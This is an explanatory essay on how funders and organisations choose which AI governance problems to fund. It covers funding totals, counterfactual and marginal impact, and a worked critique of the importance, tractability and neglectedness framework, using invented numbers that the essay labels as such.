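# How funders and organisations choose which AI governance problems to work on

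## What is being chosen, and who does the choosing?

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI, as well as the work of studying and changing them. Foundations, governments, companies and private donors pay for that work. None can pay for all of it, and skilled people are often harder to find than money, so each has to decide which problems to take up and what kind of work to support.

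Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on AI audits, in which outsiders check whether an AI system is as safe as its developer claims. Three organisations each apply for the whole sum. A university group wants to study which audit methods catch dangerous faults. A campaign group wants a law requiring developers to submit to audits. A training organisation wants to run a fellowship that turns engineers and lawyers into auditors.

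The study is research. The campaign is advocacy, meaning work to persuade officials, legislators, companies or the public to adopt a policy. The fellowship is capacity building (also called field-building), which adds people, skills and institutions to a field. Another kind of work is implementation, which starts once a rule exists and includes drafting the standard that spells out what an auditor must examine and staffing the office that enforces the rule. For example, the French think tank CeSIA is working with the European Union's AI Office on tests for harmful manipulation, for use under the EU's AI Act, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by CeSIA's head.

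Funders draw the lines between these kinds of work in different places. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest grantmaker in the field, divides its AI grants into technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building, according to its *AI Program Update* (2025). But its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects invited training and mentorship programmes alongside work on policy, law and international coordination. The auditor fellowship could therefore appear under governance in one list and capacity building in another, which is one reason totals for "governance" are hard to compare.

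### What the $10 million would change

A theory of change is the series of steps by which a funder expects a project to reach its goal. For the campaign, the steps might be that legislators hear the case, a bill passes, a regulator enforces it, and developers fix the problems auditors find. Writing out the steps shows where the project could fail. The law might pass in a country with almost no qualified auditors, or the fellows might finish their training and have nothing to audit because no law or contract provides for audits.

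Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fellowship spends its $10 million on 50 auditors, at $200,000 each, and that 30 of them would have become auditors anyway. The grant has then added 20 auditors, at $500,000 each. The same comparison applies to the funder. If another foundation would have paid for the fellowship a month later, the $10 million has mostly freed that foundation's money, and its effect is whatever that foundation does with the money instead.

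Marginal impact is the good done by the next dollar or the next worker, rather than the average good done by each. Suppose, ignoring the counterfactual correction, that the first $5 million trains 30 of the 50 auditors and the second $5 million trains the other 20. The average cost is still $200,000 per auditor, but each auditor trained with the second $5 million costs $250,000. A funder deciding whether to give $5 million or $10 million should use the $250,000 figure.

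That rise in cost is an example of diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort on a problem achieves less than the one before. The fellowship takes the strongest applicants and the best supervisors first. The campaign's returns could fall more steeply, and extra money could even do harm. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and that donors who push them "to the limit and beyond" would invite a forceful backlash. But returns don't always fall from the first dollar. The CeSIA essay argues that a single meeting with an official changes almost nothing, and that it takes repeated contact from independent voices to persuade them. If so, a campaign that can fund only one round of meetings may achieve less per dollar than one that can fund five.

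### How large the field is

The impact of another $10 million depends on how much money is already there, and that amount has changed quickly. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, into AI grants that year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September more than $1 billion was on track for 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These sums cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", so they don't measure governance spending. The 2026 figure also should not be confused with the $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all its causes in 2025, including global health and animal welfare.

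For the field as a whole, the most detailed tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. It again covers all AI safety, and it describes many of its own numbers as best guesses. Its largest entries, by expected giving in 2026, are these:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser to donors | $409M | $1,000M |
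| OpenAI Foundation | Foundation with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit grantmaker | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for individual donors | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M |
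| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund | about $15M | $40M |

Including the smaller funders, the entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of each total. The totals count some money twice because funders give through one another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because Manifund adds up two of Coefficient's funds from the public grants database. Some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

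Figures for governance funding alone are scarce and old. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field's research directions through a dataset of events, puts governance funding at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold rise. These figures miss the growth of the last three years and depend on what one dataset counts as governance. By that count, a single $10 million grant would have equalled more than half of all governance spending in 2023.

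Funding for AI safety is usually compared with funding for climate change. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites philanthropic funding of $9–15 billion for climate in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Manifund's entries for 2025 fall in the middle of that range, even though the field's largest funder doubled its giving in between, so the two totals evidently cover different things. If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level and Manifund's forecast for 2026 is right, the ratio is now closer to five to eight times. Coefficient was writing to attract new donors, and the older, higher ratio suits that purpose better.

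The count of people does concern governance, broadly understood. The CeSIA essay cites a 2025 estimate of about 45 non-technical AI safety organisations with some 500 people, and adds that only about a fifth of those people do advocacy. It compares this with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations that the United Nations climate convention had admitted as observers by its 2025 conference. The author runs an advocacy group and says that readers should discount for it. The estimate could be too high or too low, because it includes officials at the European AI Office and policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but leaves out academics who work on the same questions under another name. Even if the true number were three times as high, 50 new auditors would be a noticeable addition.

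### Who chooses, and why they choose differently

Given the same three proposals, different funders would choose differently, and much of the disagreement comes from their aims. Coefficient Giving concentrates on worst-case catastrophes because it reasons that preventing them is a public good which markets neglect, that competition gives companies a motive to skimp on safety, and that governments have been slow. It would want the audits to catch systems that could help someone make a pathogen or that could escape human control. The European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund, pays public interest groups to hold AI's makers and users to account. Its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes the fund's purpose as AI "that works for everyone, not just the powerful few". It might back the same audit law but want quite different inspections. Foundations with a general remit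 also take part, though tallies of AI safety funding often miss them. Manifund's table, for example, has no row for the Packard Foundation. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, totalling $450,000, for international dialogues among scientists on AI risk, and the foundation files the more recent one under democracy, rights and governance.

A funder's options also depend on its size. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial grant of $10 million, about one per cent of what it expects to commit in 2026, for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The same sum would have been nearly a third of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended across 88 grants in 2025. The European AI & Society Fund had awarded €13.6 million in total since 2020.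 A funder of that size would more likely pay for a tenth of the study, or for two of the campaign's staff, than choose among the three proposals as they stand.

In policy work, it also matters who the funder is. Coefficient Giving observes that a right-of-centre group benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy from having European ones. It also notes that Good Ventures declines some grants Coefficient thinks promising, including some to conservative groups. Many grantees also want no single source to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. For these reasons, Coefficient says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. Nobody outside Coefficient has checked that multiple,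 and Coefficient has a stake in donors believing it, but the mechanism is plausible. The audit campaign might achieve more with $10 million from a new donor than with the same amount from its existing one.

A related worry is independence from the AI industry. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default give a malaria charity any equity they acquire by investing in AI companies, so that they have no financial interest in firms their policy grants might affect.

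Individual donors answer to no board, and their choices closely follow their convictions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lists data-centre certification, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities, and would presumably find the audit law attractive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $14 million of his own money into a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments because he was concerned about how ordinary people would live if AI remade the economy, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* points out that small donors can fund some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, that cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money. Individual giving could soon grow enormously. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's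 seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. However, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI rather than to global health or animal welfare.

Companies are in an odd position as funders because they would be the ones audited. Leading developers and philanthropic partners set up a joint AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in late 2023. The grants listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* went largely to measuring dangerous capabilities, such as the cyber skills of AI agents, which is much closer to the audit study than to the audit law. Some industry money has also gone to a super PAC, an American committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, which aims to discourage regulation. According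 to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, it started with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations, and committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of election money. Philanthropic totals leave out the spending on both sides, but a funder considering the audit campaign would need to take it into account.

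Governments can write the audit law themselves, so their grants tend to go to research and skills. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, to which Anthropic, OpenAI and several philanthropies contribute. In China, the field gets little private funding. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", despite the country's 539 billionaires, and attributes this partly to a 2016 law that places charity under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Chinese government wants charities to deliver services it has approved, not to set the political agenda, which would rule out most of what the audit campaign proposes.

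Research organisations also choose, because a grant for general support lets them set their own agenda. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* sets out plans for a larger presence in Washington, new lines of research, and training for careers outside research and policy. A group like this could use the $10 million for some of the study and some of the fellowship, and its choice would depend heavily on who already works there.

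Individuals also choose between problems when they decide where to work. A foundation can split its budget among the three proposals, but an engineer can take only one full-time job, and has to weigh salary, visas and talent along with the good the job might do. ChinaTalk notes that in China, a graduate who worries about AI risk is still expected to find a "real" job eventually. These decisions matter more where money is plentiful. Coefficient Giving now says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

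## How does the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework rank problems?

The three proposals for $10 million all address the same problem, a shortage of reliable AI audits. Before choosing among them, a funder has to decide whether audits deserve the money more than other problems, such as data centre security or the rules for military AI. The best-known method for that comparison, the ITN framework, rates each problem on its importance (how much good solving it completely would do), tractability (how much of it a given percentage increase in effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little money and labour it already receives).

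### From a list of questions to a formula

The framework began at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in a project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's 2012 post *Strategic Cause Selection* argues that foundations analyse their grantees carefully but choose their causes "from the heart", even though the choice of cause probably explains most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do. It proposes looking for causes with a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, too few people who could close that gap through markets or politics, and too few other strong philanthropists. These criteria include versions of importance and neglectedness but mostly leave out tractability.

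GiveWell's *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) made causes, rather than charities or projects, the thing to compare. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied the idea to American policy in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (May 2014). He asked how much good a small, medium or large victory would do, how likely victory was, and how much of the existing advocacy pushed towards similar goals. He thought he could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important one and a relatively unimportant one, but he had limited confidence even in that. So he didn't multiply the factors together, and instead looked for causes that stood out on one and did relatively well on the other two.

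The arithmetic came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, and from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. According to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt developed the formal definitions in late 2014 and 80,000 Hours published its version in 2016. That version uses "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability.

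### The formula, with numbers

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from what a funder wants to know, the good done by an extra dollar, and splits it into three ratios:

good done per extra dollar =

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

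The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them leaves good done per extra dollar, because "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, and so cancel. The equation is therefore true by definition for any problem, and any error has to come from the numbers that people put into it.

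All the numbers in this example are invented. A funder has another $1 million and two problems to choose from. The last column shows problem A again with lower tractability.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem A, less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good from solving it in full | 1,000 units | 3,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Current spending per year | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Increase from a further $1 million | 10% | 1% | 10% |
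| Tractability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Share solved | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Good done | 1.0 unit | 0.3 units | 0.2 units |

Problem B is three times as important as problem A, but $1 million is a ten times larger proportional increase in funding for A. If both have a tractability of 0.01, A scores more than three times as high as B. The order reverses when A's tractability falls below 0.003, so B ranks higher at 0.002. In AI governance, nobody can measure tractability precisely enough to tell 0.002 from 0.01.

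80,000 Hours describes tractability as the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. The table assumes that a 10 per cent increase in effort would solve a tenth as much as a doubling. If returns diminish, it would solve more than a tenth as much. On the logarithmic curve described below, the first two results would be about 1.4 and 0.4 units, and A would still rank first.

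80,000 Hours converts each factor into a score on which two extra points mean a factor of ten, then adds the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers because the scores are logarithmic. Spending of $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and $100 million scores 6. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. A beats B by about one point, so the ranking in the table is a close call. Two topics within AI governance probably seldom differ by a factor of 100, so the method is better suited to choosing between whole fields, such as AI governance and malaria, than between topics such as audits and data-centre security.

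### Why neglectedness depends on diminishing returns

The usual reason for favouring neglected problems is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of a problem. If R is the resources spent, T the tractability and I the importance, total impact is I × T × log(R), and the impact of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, I × T × 1/R. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) sets out this derivation, in which neglectedness is 1/R. If two problems are equally important and tractable but one has ten times the resources, the next dollar spent on it has a tenth of the impact.

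If returns don't diminish, neglectedness doesn't help a funder choose between problems. Suppose that every $1 million solves 0.1 per cent of either problem, however much others have already spent. Then the next $1 million does 1 unit of good on A and 3 on B, so the funder should choose B. The formula still gives the right answer. A 1 per cent increase in B's resources now solves 0.1 per cent of the problem, so its tractability is 0.1 rather than 0.01, which exactly cancels its disadvantage in neglectedness. But the funder would have done better to ignore current spending. For cases like this, the philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have replaced neglectedness with a factor they call leverage. As *ITN framework* explains, leverage describes how the work already under way affects the value of more work, so it also covers constant or increasing returns.

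Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, a good first approximation. One of his examples is drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. He suggests that the law could also cover lobbying for a range of related policy changes, but his data come only from drugs, manufacturing costs and living standards.

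Cotton-Barratt's theoretical argument for the law also relies on assumptions: the field contains many separate problems, their difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, their benefits don't depend on their difficulty, and none of them dwarfs the rest. Each doubling of resources then yields about the same benefit, whether people begin with the easiest problems or with the best value for money. A programme of state bills, technical standards and procurement rules might meet these assumptions, but a field whose success depends on one treaty would not.

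Some evidence also suggests that returns fall more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones, though it's unclear how well a count of contributors measures progress. With square-root returns, ten times the money cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of about three rather than ten. If returns on problems A and B followed the square-root pattern, A's lead would shrink from a factor of more than three to about 5 per cent. *Against neglectedness* (2017) argues that 80,000 Hours' definitions give neglectedness too much weight, which could well be true for a field as young as AI governance.

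The rate of spending also changes. On the tally described earlier, funding for AI safety as a whole may more than triple between 2025 and 2026. With logarithmic returns and constant tractability, the next dollar would then do less than a third as much good as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours recommends considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. In this field, if a grant takes a year to arrange, the problem may well be much more crowded when the money arrives than when the funder assessed it.

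### Campaigns that need a minimum effort

Some work achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit law worth 100 units will pass if its supporters spend at least $5 million and fail otherwise. Another $1 million changes nothing if they have $1 million but secures the law if they have $4 million, so it achieves more in the less neglected campaign. A funder who could give the campaign with $1 million the missing $4 million would still get 25 units per $1 million, so funders should evaluate the whole gap rather than the next dollar.

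In practice, nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and because of this uncertainty the usual formula still partly applies. Cotton-Barratt modelled problems that remain entirely unsolved until spending reaches some unknown level, and named political lobbying as a possible case. Suppose a funder believes that passing a law will take between $1 million and $100 million, and considers $1–10 million as likely as $10–100 million. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then log(z/1) ÷ log(100/1), with z in millions, which gives 50 per cent at $10 million. Going from $1 million to $2 million adds 15 percentage points, and going from $10 million to $20 million adds the same amount at ten times the cost. Expected returns therefore follow a logarithmic curve, even though the campaign itself will either win or lose.

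If the campaign has spent $10 million without success, the funder can rule out every threshold below that sum. The next $1 million then has about a 4 per cent chance of success, compared with 15 per cent for the $1 million that took spending from $1 million to $2 million.

The smoothing fails when a large part of the cost is predictable. A group that must pay its staff through a full legislative session before any vote takes place knows that a small budget will achieve nothing. Its estimates of the budget it needs will cluster just above that fixed cost, and returns will rise before they fall. CeSIA's head describes a threshold of this sort in claiming that one meeting with an official achieves almost nothing. 80,000 Hours considers increasing returns more likely within organisations than across whole problems. Returns on spending to improve AI audits in general may diminish while one campaign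 is still too small to work, so a funder considering a grant to that campaign needs to know how the campaign's own returns change with funding.

### How much does tractability vary?

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives the three factors from the same model in a different way, by comparing spending a dollar on research now with spending it a year later. If z is the total spent so far, the extra dollar has a chance k/z of producing a solution this year. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model assumes that the chance of success is inversely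 proportional to past spending.

Cotton-Barratt's more useful result is that k equals p ÷ log(y/z), where z is spending so far and p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. Because of the logarithm, large errors about difficulty have small effects on k. If a funder thinks a problem will need 1,000 times the effort so far when the true figure is ten times, the estimate of k is off by only a factor of three. To illustrate the model, he supposed that nuclear fusion had annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. On these figures, each extra dollar produces $22 of benefit. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, similarly estimates that tractability spans only two or three orders of magnitude,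 compared with eight for importance and six for neglectedness on 80,000 Hours' scales.

Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, and it can vary widely because the chance of success, p, is outside the logarithm. If a law has a 1 per cent chance of ever passing rather than a 50 per cent chance, its tractability falls fifty-fold. For a scientific question, p may depend mostly on whether an answer exists, whereas for a law it depends on who holds office and who objects, so it can change within a year.

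Coefficient Giving has responded to that difficulty by giving tractability somewhat less weight than it did a decade ago and importance much more, according to *Strategic Cause Selection*, its current account of its criteria. It reasons that a cause that looks intractable in year two may look tractable in year five, and gives the example of its early support for the American movement to allow more housing, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. Coefficient chose that example after the movement had won, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

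### What critics object to

In everyday use the three factors overlap. If almost nobody trains AI auditors, a scorer might count that fact three times, giving the problem high marks for neglectedness, for tractability because the easy steps remain untaken, and for importance because the shortage is still severe. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2014 that he could not fully assess importance without tractability, or tractability without crowdedness. Scorers can avoid this by holding the other factors constant, for instance by asking how tractable the problem would be if it received as much money as its rivals. The formula does this automatically if people keep to its definitions. If they raise A's tractability tenfold merely because A is neglected, A's lead over B grows from about three to one to about thirty-three to one.

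Scorers also choose where to draw a problem's boundaries. As 80,000 Hours points out, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health. Some of that difference is real, but careless definitions can create false differences. Suppose someone divides problem B into ten equal parts, each worth 300 units and receiving $10 million a year. A further $1 million on any part still yields 0.3 units, the same as before the division. If the scorer combines the spending on one part with the importance of the whole, the result is 3 units, which is ten times too high. This error alone could make a narrow problem such as "AI audits in Chile" look like an extraordinary opportunity.

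A problem may also be neglected because it is hopeless, so 80,000 Hours says that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but attracts little direct research, partly because many scientists think it very hard to slow. In principle a low tractability score would correct for this, as it did for A in the table, but tractability is the least reliable of the scores, so a funder also needs to explain why others have stayed away. With lead poisoning, there is a fairly convincing case that hopelessness wasn't the reason, because cheap measures existed. According to Coefficient Giving, lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year and used to attract only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy, yet after the authorities in Bangladesh acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found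 blood lead levels about 30 per cent lower. AI governance has no comparable demonstration. The case for it relies more on the argument that markets and governments undervalue protection from catastrophes, which explains why others would neglect the problem but does not show that a funder can solve it.

Another objection, which Dickens (2016) argues in *Evaluation frameworks*, is that the framework assesses problems, whereas funders support particular interventions, such as lobbying for a given bill. He would use the framework for a rough overview and then estimate the impact of each intervention directly, adjusting for the strength of the evidence. This is a sound objection to using the framework for the $10 million, because all three applicants want to improve audits, so the study, the campaign and the fellowship would get the same problem score. A comment on Dickens's essay suggests scoring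 the best intervention within each problem instead, which is close to his approach.

GiveWell had already given reasons for choosing causes before projects. When it tried to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, it first had to survey who else funded such work. In unfamiliar areas, its opinions of individual projects changed rapidly as it learned more. It also thought that good projects might appear only after a funder had committed to a cause. These reasons support using the framework to decide where to hire staff and build knowledge. A funder that already has an AI governance team, as Coefficient does, has made that decision, so the framework is less useful to it.

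Informal scoring is weaker than the formula it is based on. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an introduction to the framework, describes it as an equation that very few people try to solve. Many users instead score each factor out of ten. If they add the scores, a problem with 10 for importance, 10 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability gets 20 and outranks a problem with 6 for each, which gets 18. If the 0 means that nothing can be done, the first problem should get no money. Dickens objects to adding scores because the factors matter only through their effect on marginal impact. 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scores avoid this arithmetic error, but most of their inputs are still judgements, and 80,000 Hours considers other evidence before reaching a conclusion.

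The most fundamental objection is that the framework is redundant. Its three factors together give the good done by an extra dollar, and a funder who can estimate that directly doesn't need to measure the whole problem or the money already spent on it. 80,000 Hours answers that direct estimates are extremely hard to make for political advocacy, original research and fields without well-studied interventions. Much of AI governance fits all three descriptions. But a funder who can't estimate what $1 million of advocacy would achieve can hardly estimate what doubling advocacy would achieve. Splitting the estimate into factors still requires a difficult guess, but it shows how much depends on that guess. Importance divided by current spending is 100 units per $1 million for A and 30 for B, so A is the better choice unless its tractability is less than three-tenths of B's. A funder may be able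 to judge whether it is that low from the strength of the opposition and the number of parties who must agree, even without a figure for either problem's tractability.

Coefficient Giving uses both methods where it can. Its *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) summarises a paper by Emily Oehlsen, one of its managing directors, on its global health and wellbeing grants. The paper pairs the framework with the principle that the last dollar spent in each area should do the same amount of good. This principle is easier to apply in health, where years of healthy life provide a common measure, than in AI governance.

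### What is different about governance

The "share solved" for a law has to reflect both its chance of passing and how well it would work. Suppose that doubling the effort behind an audit law would raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points, that there is a 50% chance a regulator would enforce it, and that enforcement would remove a tenth of the danger from faulty systems. Tractability is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.01, the figure for A in the table. If doubts about the regulator's budget cut the chance of enforcement to 10%, tractability falls to 0.002 and A ranks below B.

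The calculation treats a 1 per cent chance of solving the whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 1 per cent improvement. 80,000 Hours adopts this convention and calls it a good approximation. The convention suits a funder with many independent bets better than one who can afford only a single campaign. Karnofsky's separate estimates for small, medium and large victories are a useful addition because legislatures often pass a weaker version of a bill instead of rejecting it.

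A campaign for regulation can also provoke opponents to spend more, which doesn't happen when a charity buys bed nets to prevent malaria. The super PAC described earlier shows how large that opposition can be. Suppose that a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent on it, and that each side has $10 million. Another $1 million for the supporters raises the chance from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If the opponents match it, the chance stays at 50 per cent. If they add $3 million, it falls to 45.8 per cent. Real politics is less mechanical, but a funder who assumes that opponents will do nothing will usually overestimate tractability. Counting only supporters' money also makes a bitterly contested issue look neglected. Karnofsky regarded a crowded cause at a stalemate as unusually intractable, and he counted defending the status quo against a harmful change as a victory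 in itself.

Finally, a policy can do harm. An audit law might let developers certify unsafe systems and then discourage legislators from returning to the subject. If a further $1 million raises the chance of a sound law, worth 100 units, by 4 percentage points, and the chance of a hollow law, worth minus 150, by 2 points, the expected gain is 1 unit. If the chance of the hollow law rises by 3 points instead, the grant does an expected half a unit of harm. Tractability is then negative, and greater importance or neglectedness increases the harm. With a tractability of minus 0.01, a further $1 million would do 1.0 unit of damage on problem A and only 0.3 on problem B, because it's a larger proportional increase for A. 80,000 Hours' tractability scale can't represent this case, because its lowest score, 0, means that doubling effort would solve 0.01 per cent of the problem.

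## How do researchers list the problems and find the neglected ones?

The ITN formula requires a named problem and a figure for the resources it already receives. Researchers find problems in research agendas and reviews, and measure resources by counting money, people, papers or policy documents. Choices at both steps can raise or lower a problem's rank before anyone scores it.

### One problem on four lists

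If two countries agree not to train AI systems above a certain size, each may want to check that the other is complying. Researchers recognise this kind of verification as a problem in AI governance, but their lists put it in quite different places.

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), one of the field's early research agendas, frames the overall problem and lists the questions that could be pivotal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes Dafoe's focus as mainly social and political, covering lost jobs, inequality, shifts in national power and AI races. In an agenda like this, verification is part of the larger question of how rivals that don't trust each other could stop racing. A funder who started there would probably look for international relations scholars.

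*Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, sorts work by its purpose. Problem-clarifying research studies the challenge, option-identifying research maps who could act and by what means, and prescriptive work proposes policies. Verification, for example, would appear in all three categories, as case studies of past arms control, a survey of what states can inspect, and draft treaty terms. A funder can use the categories to see how far work on a problem has got. If historians have studied inspections at length but nobody has drafted terms for AI, the drafting is a likely gap. The review's author sees a similar imbalance across the field, with more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals.

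Reuel and colleagues go into finer detail, but only on technical questions. Their grid crosses capacities, such as assessing and verifying, with what they apply to: data, computing power, models and deployed systems. The verification row includes problems such as confirming where chips are, what computations they are running and what data a developer trained on. Reuel and colleagues also match problems to disciplines, such as chip problems to cryptographers and hardware engineers. A funder could write a call for proposals straight from the grid. But it doesn't cover whether either country would sign an agreement or what would happen to one that cheated, and they don't claim that the tools are feasible. Of the three audit proposals, the study fits the grid well, under "verifiable audits" and outside access to models, but the audit law and the fellowship don't fit anywhere on it.

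The opinions of the person compiling a list can also keep a problem off it. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, say that their list follows what seems most important to Barnard, who had been an independent researcher for less than a year. He doubts that international agreements on AI will matter very much, so that part of the list mostly concerns whether agreements work at all, for example why the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals was so effective. Someone who relied on this list might never think of funding verification, whereas the technical grid might lead them to fund it without asking whether a treaty is likely.

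Reviews can also reveal gaps directly. In *Advanced AI Governance*, an entry with no sources marks a topic on which the author found little work. However, the author estimates that the review captures at best about 70 per cent of the work on many questions. If it had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing each paper, a topic with two papers would look empty about one time in eleven. The true rate is probably higher, because whole lines of work stay unpublished and the review would miss all the work in each line at once.

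### What "near-term" and "long-term" hide

Researchers often divide AI problems into near-term ones, such as biased algorithms, and long-term ones, such as superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that this division treats four separate choices as one, and that each is a matter of degree. Researchers can focus on today's AI systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), and on immediate effects or those far in the future (impacts). They can prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones (certainty), and they can consider harms of every size or only the largest (extremity).

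Confusing these choices leads people to argue about the wrong thing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't assume superhuman AI will arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now, which a survey of arrival dates could not settle.

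The division also hides problems that fall between the two groups. For example, if a government uses today's software to decide who gets benefits and the software is unfair, the resulting inequality could last for generations, so a current capability would have a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that researchers have neglected such questions, along with the effects AI will have on particular sectors over five to ten years. They did not count papers or grants to test this, and their own research is mostly in the area they call neglected, though they say they chose it for that reason. If a funder tallies work only as near-term or long-term, the tally could not show this gap even if it were large.

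### Counting money and people

The formula uses spending, which is the hardest measure to obtain for a single topic. The tallies described earlier mostly cover AI safety as a whole and omit most of what companies and governments spend on their own staff. A topic can also look unfunded because its funders file it under another name, as the Packard Foundation does with its dialogues on AI risk.

Headcounts include work that no grant pays for, but, like the earlier estimate of about 500 people, they depend on whom the counter counts as part of the field. A total also may not show how thinly people are spread. The CeSIA essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, describes senior people saying that an institution was "already covered" when, in some cases, one person had given one talk there in 2023. Its author knows of fewer than five core AI safety organisations that spend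 any time on the United Nations, apart from a recent consultation. This is one insider's impression, but a national or global headcount would not have shown such thin coverage of particular institutions.

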